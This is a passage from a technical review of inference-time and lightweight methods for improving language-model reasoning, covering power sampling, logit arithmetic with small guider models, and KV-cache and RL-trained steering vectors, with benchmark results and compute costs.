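N·T² / (4B) tokens, or N·T / (4B) times the cost of an ordinary answer.

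With N = 10, B = 192 and the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, the multiple is 8.84. This is too low for such short answers, because the approximation leaves out the first draft and drops a term from the sum. Azizi and colleagues' fuller count, 1 + N(K + 1)/4 for an answer of K blocks, gives about 12.

The multiple also grows with the length of the answer, which is a drawback for a method meant to improve reasoning. By the simple formula, an answer of 8,192 tokens in 16 blocks takes 40 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, or 107 times as much if the blocks stay at 192 tokens.

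Power sampling is also slow. Each rewrite starts from whichever version survived the previous round, so a GPU cannot run the rounds in parallel. Azizi and colleagues found that answers took 16 to 28 times as long as normal on MATH500, and 10 to 43 times as long across four benchmarks.

Doing fewer rewrites saves a good deal of computation. Karan and Du found that two per block added 3 to 4 points over none, and that going from two to ten added no more than another 3 to 4. By the fuller count, two rewrites take about three times as much computation as an ordinary answer. However, anyone who can download the RL-trained version of either Qwen model can get a higher MATH500 score with no extra computation per answer.

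### Faster samplers

Azizi and colleagues replaced the chain of rewrites with answers that the model writes in parallel. Their method, Power-SMC, is a form of sequential Monte Carlo. It starts 64 answers at low temperature and gives each a weight. After every token, it multiplies each answer's weight by the factor c described above, so answers that pass through uncertain stretches lose weight. When a few answers hold most of the total weight, the program copies those, drops the others and resets the weights. At the end, it picks one answer at random in proportion to weight. The exponent rises gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, because starting at 4 eliminated too many candidates early and lowered accuracy by about two points.

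| Model on MATH500 | Low temperature | Metropolis-Hastings | Power-SMC | Time per answer, Metropolis-Hastings | Time per answer, Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 28.3× | 1.6× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 18.2× | 1.5× |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.8 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 16.1× | 3.1× |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 19.3× | 1.6× |

The two samplers are about equally accurate, but Power-SMC is much faster. With a 7-billion-parameter model it needed 18.4 GB of memory, so it is practical for one person using a single machine with a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

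Writing 64 answers at once is quick because it uses GPU capacity that would otherwise sit idle. It still takes roughly 64 times the computation of writing one, which is more than Metropolis-Hastings needs for a typical MATH500 answer. A GPU serving a single user has the spare capacity, but a public service with many simultaneous users is already using it for other people's questions, so 64 answers would cost the service much closer to 64 times as much as one.

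In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made fewer rewrites. They measure the model's uncertainty at each token by the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is zero when the next token is certain and large when many tokens are plausible. Their program skips any block in which the entropy never passes a threshold. On HumanEval, 56.7% of blocks stayed at low entropy throughout. In the other blocks, the program starts rewriting just before an uncertain token and generates five alternatives at once.

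They tested two versions. One rewrites only within the current block, so the multiple by which it increases computation no longer grows with the length of the answer. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it ran 3.5 to 8.5 times faster than Metropolis-Hastings on MATH500 and up to 12.6 times faster on HumanEval, using the same software for both methods. The other version can also rewrite earlier blocks. It had the best GPQA score, 42.4%, but was only 1.1 to 2.8 times faster than Metropolis-Hastings on that benchmark. The published accuracies are the best of four thresholds for each benchmark, which biases them upward. When Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight random seeds at all but the highest threshold, they found a statistically significant improvement over Metropolis-Hastings on MATH500 and similar accuracy on the other two benchmarks.

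### Does the power distribution explain the gain?

These programs are all meant to sample from the power distribution, but they may not do so. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that in practice the programs search for high-probability text rather than sample from that distribution. When Metropolis-Hastings compares two long rewrites, their log-probabilities can differ by tens of units, and a difference of ten corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The program then accepts nearly every more probable version and rejects nearly every less probable one, almost regardless of α. Talwar and colleagues also found that in Power-SMC the effective number of candidates fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, all 64 answers came from six different beginnings.

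If this is right, a cruder search should work about as well. The obvious candidate is best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one the model rates as most probable. Talwar and colleagues compared several versions on the Qwen2.5-7B base model:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| Best-of-N, by total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 |
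| Best-of-N, by average log-probability per token | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| Best-of-N with selection every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 29.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 |

They conclude that simple selection largely recreates the gain. The average-based version of best-of-N recovers 89% of Power-SMC's improvement over ordinary sampling on MATH500, but low temperature alone already provides most of that. Power-SMC adds 7.5 points beyond low temperature, and this version of best-of-N recovers 4.1 of them, a little over half. Azizi and colleagues got almost the same result in their own comparison, with 67.0% for best-of-64 and 71.5% for Power-SMC, so the two groups differ mainly in how they describe the results.

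The version that selects every 64 tokens recovers nearly all of the remaining gain. It writes 16 answers in parallel, keeps the four most probable beginnings and copies them, so it is closer to a simplified Power-SMC than to best-of-N. Its success suggests that the gain comes from discarding less probable beginnings early, and that Power-SMC's exact weighting hardly matters.

Talwar and colleagues then trained a model to match the power distribution directly, which should give better answers if that distribution is the right target. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, training collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so the most probable answers are often the shortest. The imperfect samplers had avoided this problem only because they didn't fully match the power distribution. The training method can also settle on one part of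 a distribution and ignore the rest, which may have contributed. The instruction-tuned version, which had already learned sensible answer lengths, scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA after this training, better than with any other method they tried. The trained Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, three points lower than with Power-SMC.

A small experiment in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that probability is an unreliable guide to correctness, because the best exponent varied from problem to problem. Over 20 MATH500 problems, average accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with α = 4 throughout than with the best exponent for each problem, and 13 points lower with α = 2. These gaps are exaggerated because the best exponent was chosen after the fact from five noisy results, but accuracy on some problems clearly fell with more sharpening.

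Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, generated eight answers per problem and compared a plain vote with one that weighted answers by the power distribution. The weighted vote scored 1.8 to 18.5 points lower in all six of their tests on competition mathematics and physics. On a coding benchmark, it helped two of three models.

### Harder problems

The strongest evidence against power sampling as a substitute for RL comes from tests on AIME. Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler on the model pairs from their token-replacement study, with α = 4, 16 blocks, ten rewrites per block and a limit of 8,192 tokens.

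On MATH500, power sampling raised scores by 2.35 to 3.50 points for all three base models, which was 18 to 27% of the gain from RL. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, so these gains are better compared with the 3 to 8 points that Karan and Du's sampler added to low-temperature sampling than with their 25-point gain. On that comparison, the two sets of results are broadly consistent. Replacing a few tokens with the RL model's choices scored about 8 to 12 points higher than power sampling on the same problems.

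On AIME there was no consistent gain:

| Base model | AIME year | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2024 | 16.67 | 10.00 | 9.58 | 23.13 |
| | 2025 | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 | 22.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2024 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 16.67 | 26.67 |
| | 2025 | 23.33 | 20.83 | 20.42 | 26.25 |

In the table, power sampling used an enormous amount of extra computing but showed no visible improvement over greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token. Each greedy score comes from one run on 30 problems, which is too little data to show that greedy decoding is better. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 10.00% with both ordinary sampling and power sampling.

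The share of responses with no final answer also rose, from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The acceptance rule probably explains this. Once a model starts repeating itself, it gives each next token a probability close to 1, so the factor c stays close to 1 and the program tends to keep the loop.

A more basic reason may be that the most probable solution to a hard problem is often wrong. If a wrong solution is twice as probable as the correct one under the base model, power sampling with α = 4 makes it 16 times as probable. Even on MATH500, power sampling mostly made the 4-billion-parameter model more reliable on problems it could already solve. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, compared with 408 for ordinary sampling.

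This test used only one configuration, with blocks of 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du note that longer blocks need more rewrites, so more rewrites might have helped, but this set-up already takes about 40 times as much compute as an ordinary answer.

The faster samplers do not resolve this question, because neither Azizi and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested AIME, and Guo and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. Faster sampling would make longer searches practical on hard problems, but it would not help if the search favours wrong answers.

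Choosing more carefully where to rewrite might help. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, point out that a random position seldom reaches back to an early decision. If the choice of method comes at token 30 of a 600-token solution, only one rewrite in 20 can change it, and the others just reword the details. Their program picks positions where the model's entropy has just jumped. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they correct the acceptance rule for this uneven choice, so the target is still the power distribution. On benchmarks including AIME 2026, they report higher scores than the standard sampler and RL-trained models, and in most settings higher scores than best-of-N with a similar number of tokens.

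This is the best reason to think power sampling could work on hard problems. AIME 2026 also took place after the release of the models Zhou and colleagues tested, so memorised solutions can't explain the result. But one year's AIME is a small test, and a related idea failed when Zhang and colleagues tried it. They limited the rewrites to positions where the base and RL models were predicted to differ, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.84% on 120 AIME problems, against 10.00% with ordinary sampling. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 24% of the problems, against 30% with ordinary sampling. Running Zhou and colleagues' sampler on those 120 problems, with the same token limit and the same RL model for comparison, would show which result holds.

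## Logit arithmetic: a small reasoning model guides a large one

Token replacement recovered most of what RL had taught a base model, but it needed a reasoning model as large as the base model. A much smaller reasoning model would be far more useful as a guide. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the token-replacement experiments.) In their method, ThinkLogit, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters adjusts the logits of a base model with 32 billion.

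### Adding what training changed

ThinkLogit runs three models on the same text: the large model, a small reasoning model (the "guider") and the small base model from which the guider was made. At every token, the program computes

fused logits = large model's logits + α × (small reasoning model's logits − small base model's logits)

and picks the next token from the result. The number α sets the strength of the guidance and is normally 1. Here is one step with a vocabulary of three tokens:

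| Token | Large model | Small reasoning model | Small base model | Difference | Fused logit | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 55% → 15% |
| We | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 33% → 15% |
| Wait | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | +2.5 | 3.0 | 12% → 69% |

The subtraction is needed because a small model's logits reflect its mistakes as well as its reasoning habits. If both small models give similarly high logits to the same wrong number, those logits cancel and the large model's logit for that number is left largely unchanged. The difference keeps only what reasoning training changed. Ideally, it adds the habit of stopping to check while the large model supplies the knowledge.

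Adding logits is the same as multiplying probabilities and rescaling, so the fused probability of a token is proportional to

p_large × (p_small reasoning / p_small base)^α

In the example, training made "Wait" about 4.2 times as probable in the small model. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues relate this ratio to RL. Suppose RL maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β discourages the model from drifting away from its base. The ideal result gives an answer y the probability p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which rearranges to

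r(y) = β log [p_RL(y) / p_base(y)] + a constant

On this view, the two small models together encode the reward, and ThinkLogit applies it to the large model. This helps explain the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. The main guider learned by distillation, without such a reward. The equation also describes whole answers, whereas the program rescales probabilities at every token. Low-temperature sampling differs from the power distribution for the same reason.

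A small guider may also pass on knowledge of mathematics along with its habit of checking. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with its R1-distilled version. By a rough measure, more of the effect of the distillation training came from added knowledge of the subject than from reasoning-specific structure.

Logit arithmetic predates downloadable reasoning models. In 2024, Alisa Liu and colleagues used it in proxy-tuning to imitate fine-tuning a large model for a particular task, and Mitchell and colleagues used it in emulated fine-tuning. According to *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025), emulated fine-tuning achieved up to 73% of the helpfulness of fine-tuning the large model directly. Guiding reasoning is harder because the guidance has to remain useful over thousands of tokens.

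### Results on six benchmarks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B as the large model and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the guider. Each model generated eight answers per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long, and the scores are averages over the eight. AMC 2023 is an easier contest in the same series as AIME, MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in MATH500, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

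| Benchmark | Large model alone | Guider alone | ThinkLogit | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 35.0 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 25% |
| MATH Level 5 | 44.7 | 47.5 | 55.3 | 72.7 | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 28.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 26% |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 36.2 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 21% |

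The average score rose from 35.0 to 42.5, a relative gain of 21.5%. The largest gain, on AIME 2025, is the least useful because the 1.5-billion-parameter guider did almost as well alone. It scored 18.8%, and the 35-billion-parameter combination got only one more of the 240 answers right.

GPQA and LiveCodeBench give better evidence that the method combines the models' strengths. The guider scored 8 points below the large model on GPQA and 12 points below it on LiveCodeBench, yet adding the guider's logit difference raised the large model's scores by 5 to 6 points. This gain would be hard to explain if the small model were simply answering the questions. On one MATH500 problem about a cubic polynomial, the guider answered 100 and the large model answered 55. The combined model abandoned a faulty Python program, rechecked its algebra and reached the correct answer, 15.

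But the method closed only 30% of the average gap to R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same size as the large model and free to download. It closed 45% of the gap to s1.1-32B, a version of the large model fine-tuned on just 1,000 examples of long reasoning.

A larger guider, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, helped much more, raising the AIME 2024 score to 35.8% and the AMC score to 69.9%. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues give no score for this guider alone in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the large model added anything. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the 7-billion-parameter guider at 56.7% on AIME 2024 and the 1.5-billion-parameter guider at 28.5%. The smaller guider scored only 16.2% in the ThinkLogit experiments, so the 2026 paper's test conditions were evidently more generous. The ThinkLogit limit of 8,192 tokens may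 have cut off many answers. Even so, it makes sense for anyone who has downloaded the 7-billion-parameter model to try it by itself first.

### Longer answers and the strength of guidance

In the first version of their paper, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues report that guided answers average 5,977 tokens on AIME 2025, against 1,103 for the large model alone. To check whether length explained the gain, they tried budget forcing, which inserts "Wait" to keep the model writing. This produced about 8,000 tokens per answer but lowered the score from 8.3% to 7.1% on AIME 2025 and from 57.2% to 49.1% on AMC. The model often repeated the same conclusion. This was an extreme use of the technique, since nearly every answer must have run to the limit, but the result agrees with the finding on Qwen3-4B that badly timed "Waits" do harm.

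ThinkLogit also depends on its settings. Guidance from the first token caused repetition, so the program left the first 100 tokens to the large model. Without this delay, the AMC score was 50.9% instead of 62.2%. The strength matters even more:

| Setting | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.3 | 57.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 |
| α = 1 | 19.2 | 62.2 |
| α = 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 |

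Half-strength guidance was worse than none on both benchmarks. Perhaps it started the large model on long reasoning but was too weak to bring that reasoning to a conclusion. The later version of the paper calls the method robust because α = 1 worked for every pair of models without further tuning. That is encouraging for anyone using the published settings, but a new pair might need a different strength, and finding it would require a set of problems with known answers. The later version's formula omits the 100-token delay, but the reported AIME and AMC scores are identical to those in the first version, so the delay probably remained in the code.

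The combined model's failures show the limits of a small guider. In one problem, two players take turns to remove one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. The model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 tokens can win, but then listed 21 as a losing position. This hid the pattern (losing numbers leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5), and the model went back to checking piles one at a time until it ran out of space. In another case, it identified a contradiction between its equations but kept rereading the question instead of dropping the assumption that caused it.

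### Training the guider on the large model's mistakes

The guider learned to reason without seeing the large model's work, so it may interfere where the large model was already right. In a variant called ThinkLogit-DPO, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues gave the guider extra training to reduce this. They collected five answers from each model to every question in the two hardest levels of the MATH training set, then paired correct answers from one model with wrong answers from the other. The training rewards the guider for preferring the correct answer in each pair, whether it came from the large model or from the guider itself.

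The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the guider to increase

log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)), where r(y) = β log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and p_old and p_new are the guider's probabilities before and during training. Training the guider used 10,000 pairs and changed 78 million parameters, while the large model's weights stayed fixed.

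The variant raised plain ThinkLogit's average score only from 42.5 to 43.5. It gained 3.2 points on MATH Level 5, which resembles its training problems, but lost 1.7 on programming. On AMC, training on the full mixture of pairs gave 63.7%, while training only on pairs where the guider was right gave 57.2%, and training only on pairs where the large model was right gave 51.9%. The last two scores are below the 62.2% that the guider achieved with no extra training. For most users, a gain of one point would not justify collecting the pairs and risking a worse guider.

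### Other model families and RL-trained guiders

The formula requires all three models to share a vocabulary because it adds their logits token by token. To guide models from other families, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues matched each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary, which has to be done only once. The Qwen guider then improved Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-32B and EXAONE-3.5-32B on MATH500, by up to 25.9 points for EXAONE. This shows that guidance can work across families, but it is weak evidence about harder problems because the test used one benchmark and a single greedy answer per problem.

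They also tried guiders trained by RL. One, trained on a single example problem, raised Qwen2.5-32B by 2.9 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Another, DeepScaleR-1.5B, came from further RL on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its logit difference raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. The usual objection, that a ready-made reasoning model would be better, doesn't apply here because the large model already is one. But these gains amount to only four and seven more correct answers out of 240 on each exam, which could easily be chance.

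In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to study RL-trained guiders more thoroughly. They reasoned that if RL changes only a few tokens, it might change similar ones in small and large models. Their guiders came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained by RL from Qwen2.5 base models of several sizes. The scores below are averages over 32 runs, except the base model's, which come from greedy decoding.

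| Model | Parameters in memory | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B base model | 32 billion | 68.6 | 3.3 | 52.5 |
| 7B RL model alone | 7 billion | 76.3 | 15.6 | 55.9 |
| 32B base guided by the 7B pair | 46 billion | 79.0 | 16.4 | 58.4 |
| 14B RL model alone | 14 billion | 78.2 | 14.4 | 58.7 |
| 32B base guided by the 14B pair | 60 billion | 80.7 | 18.3 | 65.2 |
| 32B RL model | 32 billion | 81.3 | 27.6 | 69.6 |

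With the 14-billion-parameter pair, RAST recovered 95% of the gap on MATH500 and an average of 85% over six mathematics benchmarks. These percentages overstate the method's usefulness, because the guider alone scored within 2.5 points of the combination on MATH500 with less than a quarter of the parameters in memory. The 32-billion-parameter RL model scored higher than the combination on all three tests and needed about half the memory.

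RAST's recovery on AIME also depends on a very low base score. Ouyang and colleagues measured 3.3% for Qwen2.5-32B, or one problem in 30, while the ThinkLogit experiment measured 14.6% for the same model by sampling. With a base score of 14.6%, the recovery would fall from 62% to about 28%. The two set-ups differ, so this is only a rough correction.

RAST was less sensitive to guidance strength than ThinkLogit was. On MATH500, strengths from 0.3 to 1.5 all worked reasonably well. RL changes a model's predictions at only a few tokens, so a poorly chosen strength may do less damage than it does with a distilled guider. RAST also helped with programming, raising a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on three benchmarks by an average of 4.4 points.

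### What it costs, and when it is worth paying

ThinkLogit needs little extra memory when the guider is small. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models bring the total from 32 to 35 billion parameters, and all three models fit on the same two 46 GB graphics cards that the large model needs on its own. In Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues' prototype, generation slowed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second because the program ran the models one after another. Longer answers add more time than this slowdown does. At these speeds, an average AIME 2025 answer would take about 13 minutes, compared with two minutes for the unguided model.

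The length of the guided answers also weakens a claim about efficiency. ThinkLogit solved more AIME 2025 problems at least once in four attempts than the unguided large model did in 16, which Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues describe as a fourfold improvement. But four guided answers contain about 23,900 tokens, more than the 17,600 in 16 unguided ones.

Speculative decoding can remove most of the slowdown per token. The program drafts several tokens with little compute, then checks them together. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoner*, used it to cut the time per token from 0.041 to 0.028 seconds, close to the 0.026 seconds of the large model alone. Their method also needs only one small model. They trained it by RL while it was attached to a frozen larger model, so there was no base model to subtract. A small model trained with a 3-billion-parameter model added only about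 2 points on average when they moved it to models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Someone has to write and maintain this software. Ouyang and colleagues had to modify vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues suggest the method could also steer hosted models through OpenAI's logit-bias setting, but the API's limits make that impractical.

Someone who wants a 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model has no practical need for logit arithmetic. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fits on the same two cards, ran at 9.1 tokens per second in the same test and scored twice as high on AIME 2024. Logit arithmetic makes more sense for a large model that has no reasoning version, such as one an organisation has adapted to its own language or documents. The GPQA result suggests that such a model could still benefit from its knowledge, although none of these experiments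 tested an adapted model.

The other promising case is a model too large for its user to fine-tune, though the difference in size between the guider and the large model may become a problem. In the RAST experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model recovered 95% of the MATH500 gap with a 14-billion-parameter guider and 40% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A mismatched prompt explains part of that drop. But guiding a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would require either a guider that is even smaller relative to the model or one that is itself expensive to run.

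### Successors on newer models

Two 2026 projects apply related ideas to Qwen3 models without editing the logits during use. Feng and colleagues train a larger model using the difference between two small models as the signal. The larger model writes its own answers, and training makes a token more likely where RL had made it more likely in the small model. In theory, this moves the larger model towards the same product of probabilities that ThinkLogit computes, but over whole answers and with the result stored in the weights.

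Their results support subtracting the small base model. When they trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to imitate a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter RL model directly, its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to about 50%. Training on the difference between that RL model and the model it was trained from raised the score to 63.1%. The same difference raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6% and Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3%. The Qwen3-1.7B run took about four hours on eight A100 chips (32 GPU-hours), using small models that already existed. After training, the user runs only one model, at its normal speed. For anyone who can train the larger model even briefly, this is a better option than running three models for every answer.

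*Allspark* (2026) keeps the larger model frozen and uses RL to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write pieces of text that become part of the larger model's reasoning. This avoids combining logits at every token. With Qwen3-4B as the larger model, the effect was roughly neutral in mathematics and positive on other reasoning tasks. The controlled comparison used one training run per method, so it is an early sign that small models can guide newer ones through text. The neutral result in mathematics gives no reason yet to prefer this method to a better downloaded model.

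## Vectors prepared once and added to every answer

The hybrid model, token replacement and logit arithmetic all need extra models running for every token. But once someone has prepared a vector like the hybrid's bias vector, they can use it with the base model alone, with close to the normal amount of compute per token. Researchers have made such vectors by averaging, which takes little compute, and by reinforcement learning, which takes more.

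### Changing the stored prompt once

When a model reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. To work out what comes next, the layer computes a third list, a query, and compares it with the keys of the tokens so far. The better a token's key matches, the more its value contributes to the result:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and D is the length of a key. Softmax is the same conversion that turns logits into probabilities. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

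Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edited this cache. They prepared pairs of prompts with the same solved examples and the same final question. In one prompt the examples included step-by-step reasoning, written by GPT-4o, and in the other they gave only the answers. The researchers recorded the key and value of the last token in every layer and averaged the differences over N pairs:

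S_key = (1/N) Σ (key with reasoning − key without reasoning)

They computed S_value in the same way. After the model reads a user's question as usual, the program adds a multiple of S_key to the stored key of the prompt's last token, and a multiple of S_value to its stored value, in every layer.

Cache steering needs only one edit because the model uses the altered cache entry for every later token. Ordinary steering adds a vector to the activations at each token, and the effects build up through later layers and tokens, so setting the strength slightly too high can ruin the text. Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unmodified model, compared with 15 for ordinary steering. Preparing the vectors requires no gradient descent, and in one test 100 pairs worked about as well as 1,000.

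The method certainly makes models write more. Across six instruction-tuned models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters, the average answer grew from 120 to 287 tokens. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt produced 182. Accuracy changed much less:

| Benchmark | Average gain from the step-by-step prompt | Average gain from cache steering |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +1.1 | +2.6 |
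| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | +2.3 | +1.6 |

Over all four benchmarks, the prompt gained 1.4 points and cache steering 1.3. Cache steering gained almost nothing on GSM8K, where written working should help most, even though the researchers had tuned its settings for each model and benchmark. Belitsky and colleagues fairly describe the method as one that reliably induces reasoning but only occasionally improves accuracy.

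Cache steering did raise the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's GPQA Diamond score from 40.4% to 45.0%, but so did the step-by-step prompt. On a subset of MATH, cache steering raised the score from 66.2% to 73.6%. That gain is hard to rely on, because when the researchers also added the one-sentence prompt, the score fell to 65.0%, slightly below the unmodified model's.

### A backtracking vector that fails in the base model

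If the base model already contains the components of reasoning, adding a vector for a particular behaviour might switch that behaviour on. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version. They collected 300 chains of reasoning from the distilled model, marked where it backtracked, and ran both models on the same texts. For each model, they built a vector by subtraction, as in the 2025 steering study, but used activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began.

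The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, and the distilled model's own vector had about the same effect. Neither vector had this effect on the base model at any strength tested.

The base model's activations therefore contain a signal that tends to precede backtracking, but its later layers do not respond to it by backtracking. Distillation seems to have created or strengthened that response. A fixed vector only changes the input to the layers above it, so it cannot produce a behaviour that those layers cannot carry out. This may help explain why the hybrid model recovered so little from distilled models.

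The test covers only one pair of models and doesn't measure accuracy. It also counts only two words, so it would miss a base model that reconsidered in other terms. The signal often appeared where no backtracking followed, and Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several that work together. A vector found by averaging may also be the wrong one, so the natural next step is to search for a vector that makes the model's answers correct.

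### Letting reinforcement learning find the vectors

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, first released in 2025. They put a vector of zeros after every layer, froze all the original weights and trained only the vectors. For each problem x the model writes 16 answers, and a program gives each answer y a reward r, depending on whether it is correct. The training then changes the vectors in the direction

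average of [r(x, y) − b(x)] × ∇ log p(y given x)

where b(x) is the average reward for that problem and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the vectors. This is ordinary RL training, except that it can change only about 100,000 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025. The researchers sampled from the trained versions at a temperature of 1.

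| Model | Untrained, sampled at temperature 1 | Untrained, greedy | Trained vectors | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 24.8 | 42.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7 | 21.5 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

With greedy decoding as the baseline, the vectors recovered 95% of the gain from full training for Qwen and 88% for Llama. For Qwen this is an 18-point improvement with no second model or extra samples, the strongest result so far for an addition that needs little compute. The Llama result is much less useful. Greedy decoding alone provides 9.8 of the 14.1 points that the vectors appear to add, and full training was a weak standard for comparison, since the fully trained Llama solved no AIME 2025 problems.

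An earlier study by the same group shows how much a model's starting score can depend on answer format. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) rewarded only correct answers written inside a LaTeX box. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.8% on MATH500 before training, 22.1% with the vectors and 27.4% after full training. In Venhoff and colleagues' preprint, the same base model scored 27.8% with only a prompt to work step by step. The tests differ in other ways, but most of the gain from training could come from the model learning to answer the question in the expected form.

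Part of the Qwen gain comes simply from the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer, it mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" by hand gained 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of that vector's effect. The equivalent word for Llama was "Step". Opening words cannot explain the whole gain, though, because the best vectors in Qwen's middle layers averaged about 40%, compared with 29.4% for the last layer's.

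### Where a fixed vector stops working

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, by Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), helps explain why a fixed vector can work and when it fails. They trained RL versions of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, then trained vectors that make the frozen original models imitate the RL versions. Using one vector in each of a range of layers recovered over 85% of the RL gain on most of their tasks, which included mathematics, science, programming and following instructions.

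The vectors did much worse when the model they had to imitate had not been trained by RL, and training sometimes collapsed. This supports Venhoff and colleagues' finding with a different method and different models. Cai and colleagues argue that RL shifts a model's predictions only slightly, so one constant correction fits most tokens. Imitating a model trained in another way may require opposite corrections at consecutive tokens, which a constant vector can't provide.

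The layer where the vector is added also matters, for a related reason. Vectors in the lower and middle layers worked well, although they favoured no recognisable words. Vectors trained near the output clearly favoured "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively", yet they performed worse. An early vector passes through many more layers, so it can have different effects in different contexts. A late one makes "Wait" more likely everywhere, and forcing "Wait" in the wrong places lowered scores in the AIME experiments. When Cai and colleagues let the strength of the late vectors vary from token to token, performance improved at all four layers they tested.

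The same pattern appears in image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that vectors trained by RL on a frozen model improved it more than full RL did. But a small adapter recovered more of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning on examples than vectors of the same size.

### From vectors to adapters

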